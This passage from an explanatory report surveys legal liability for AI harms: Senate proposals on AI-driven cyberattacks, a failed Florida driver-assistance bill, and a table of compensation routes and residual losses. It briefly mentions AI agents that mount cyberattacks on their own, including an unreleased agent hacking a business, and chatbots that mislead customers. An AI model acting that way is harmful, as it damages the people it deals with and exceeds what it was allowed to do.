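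Some proposals would increase liability nationally. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want to hold the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses it. They say this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

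Criminal liability is the hardest form of liability to justify. Prosecuting a developer that ignored clear warnings would be reasonable, but punishing one whose careful safeguards failed could discourage security research and honest reporting of near misses. Civil liability can compensate the victim in both cases.

Other proposals would reduce liability. A Florida Senate bill would have limited claims against makers of advanced driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It failed in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it. If it had been law in 2019, the Benavides family might have had to recover much more of their loss from the driver.

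### Routes to compensation and the losses that remain

| Who bears the loss | Route to compensation | Loss that is likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer whom a chatbot misleads | Claim against the company that deployed it, for a careless false statement | Small sums not worth claiming, and anything above a valid contractual cap |
| User whom an AI product injures, EU | Claim against the developer for a defect, without proof of carelessness, for products released after 9 December 2026 | Purely financial loss, and injuries from advice if courts treat it as mere information |
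| Patient whom a hospital's AI injures, England | Strict liability if the AI is part of a physical product; otherwise usually negligence | Injuries from standalone software where nobody was provably careless |
| Person whom an AI search summary defames, Germany | Court order to stop, without proof of fault; damages normally require fault | Business or reputation lost before the correction |
| Rejected job applicant, US | Discrimination claim against the employer and possibly the software's developer | Random errors, and bias that the applicant can't detect |
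| Benefit claimant wrongly accused of fraud | Appeal against the agency, and sometimes a lawsuit for damages | Evictions, debts and distress during years of litigation |
| Cyclist whom a driverless vehicle hits, Great Britain | Claim against the vehicle's insurer, without proof of fault or defect | Any reduction for the cyclist's own carelessness, and injuries no payment can repair |
| Bystander whom a driver using driver assistance hits, Florida | Claims against the driver and the manufacturer, each for its own share of fault | The driver's share if the driver can't pay |
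| Business that an unreleased AI agent hacks, EU | National law, probably with proof of carelessness | Lost revenue and repair costs if it can't prove fault |
| Taxpayers, when errors drain public money | Only the government can claim, if it notices | Usually the whole loss |
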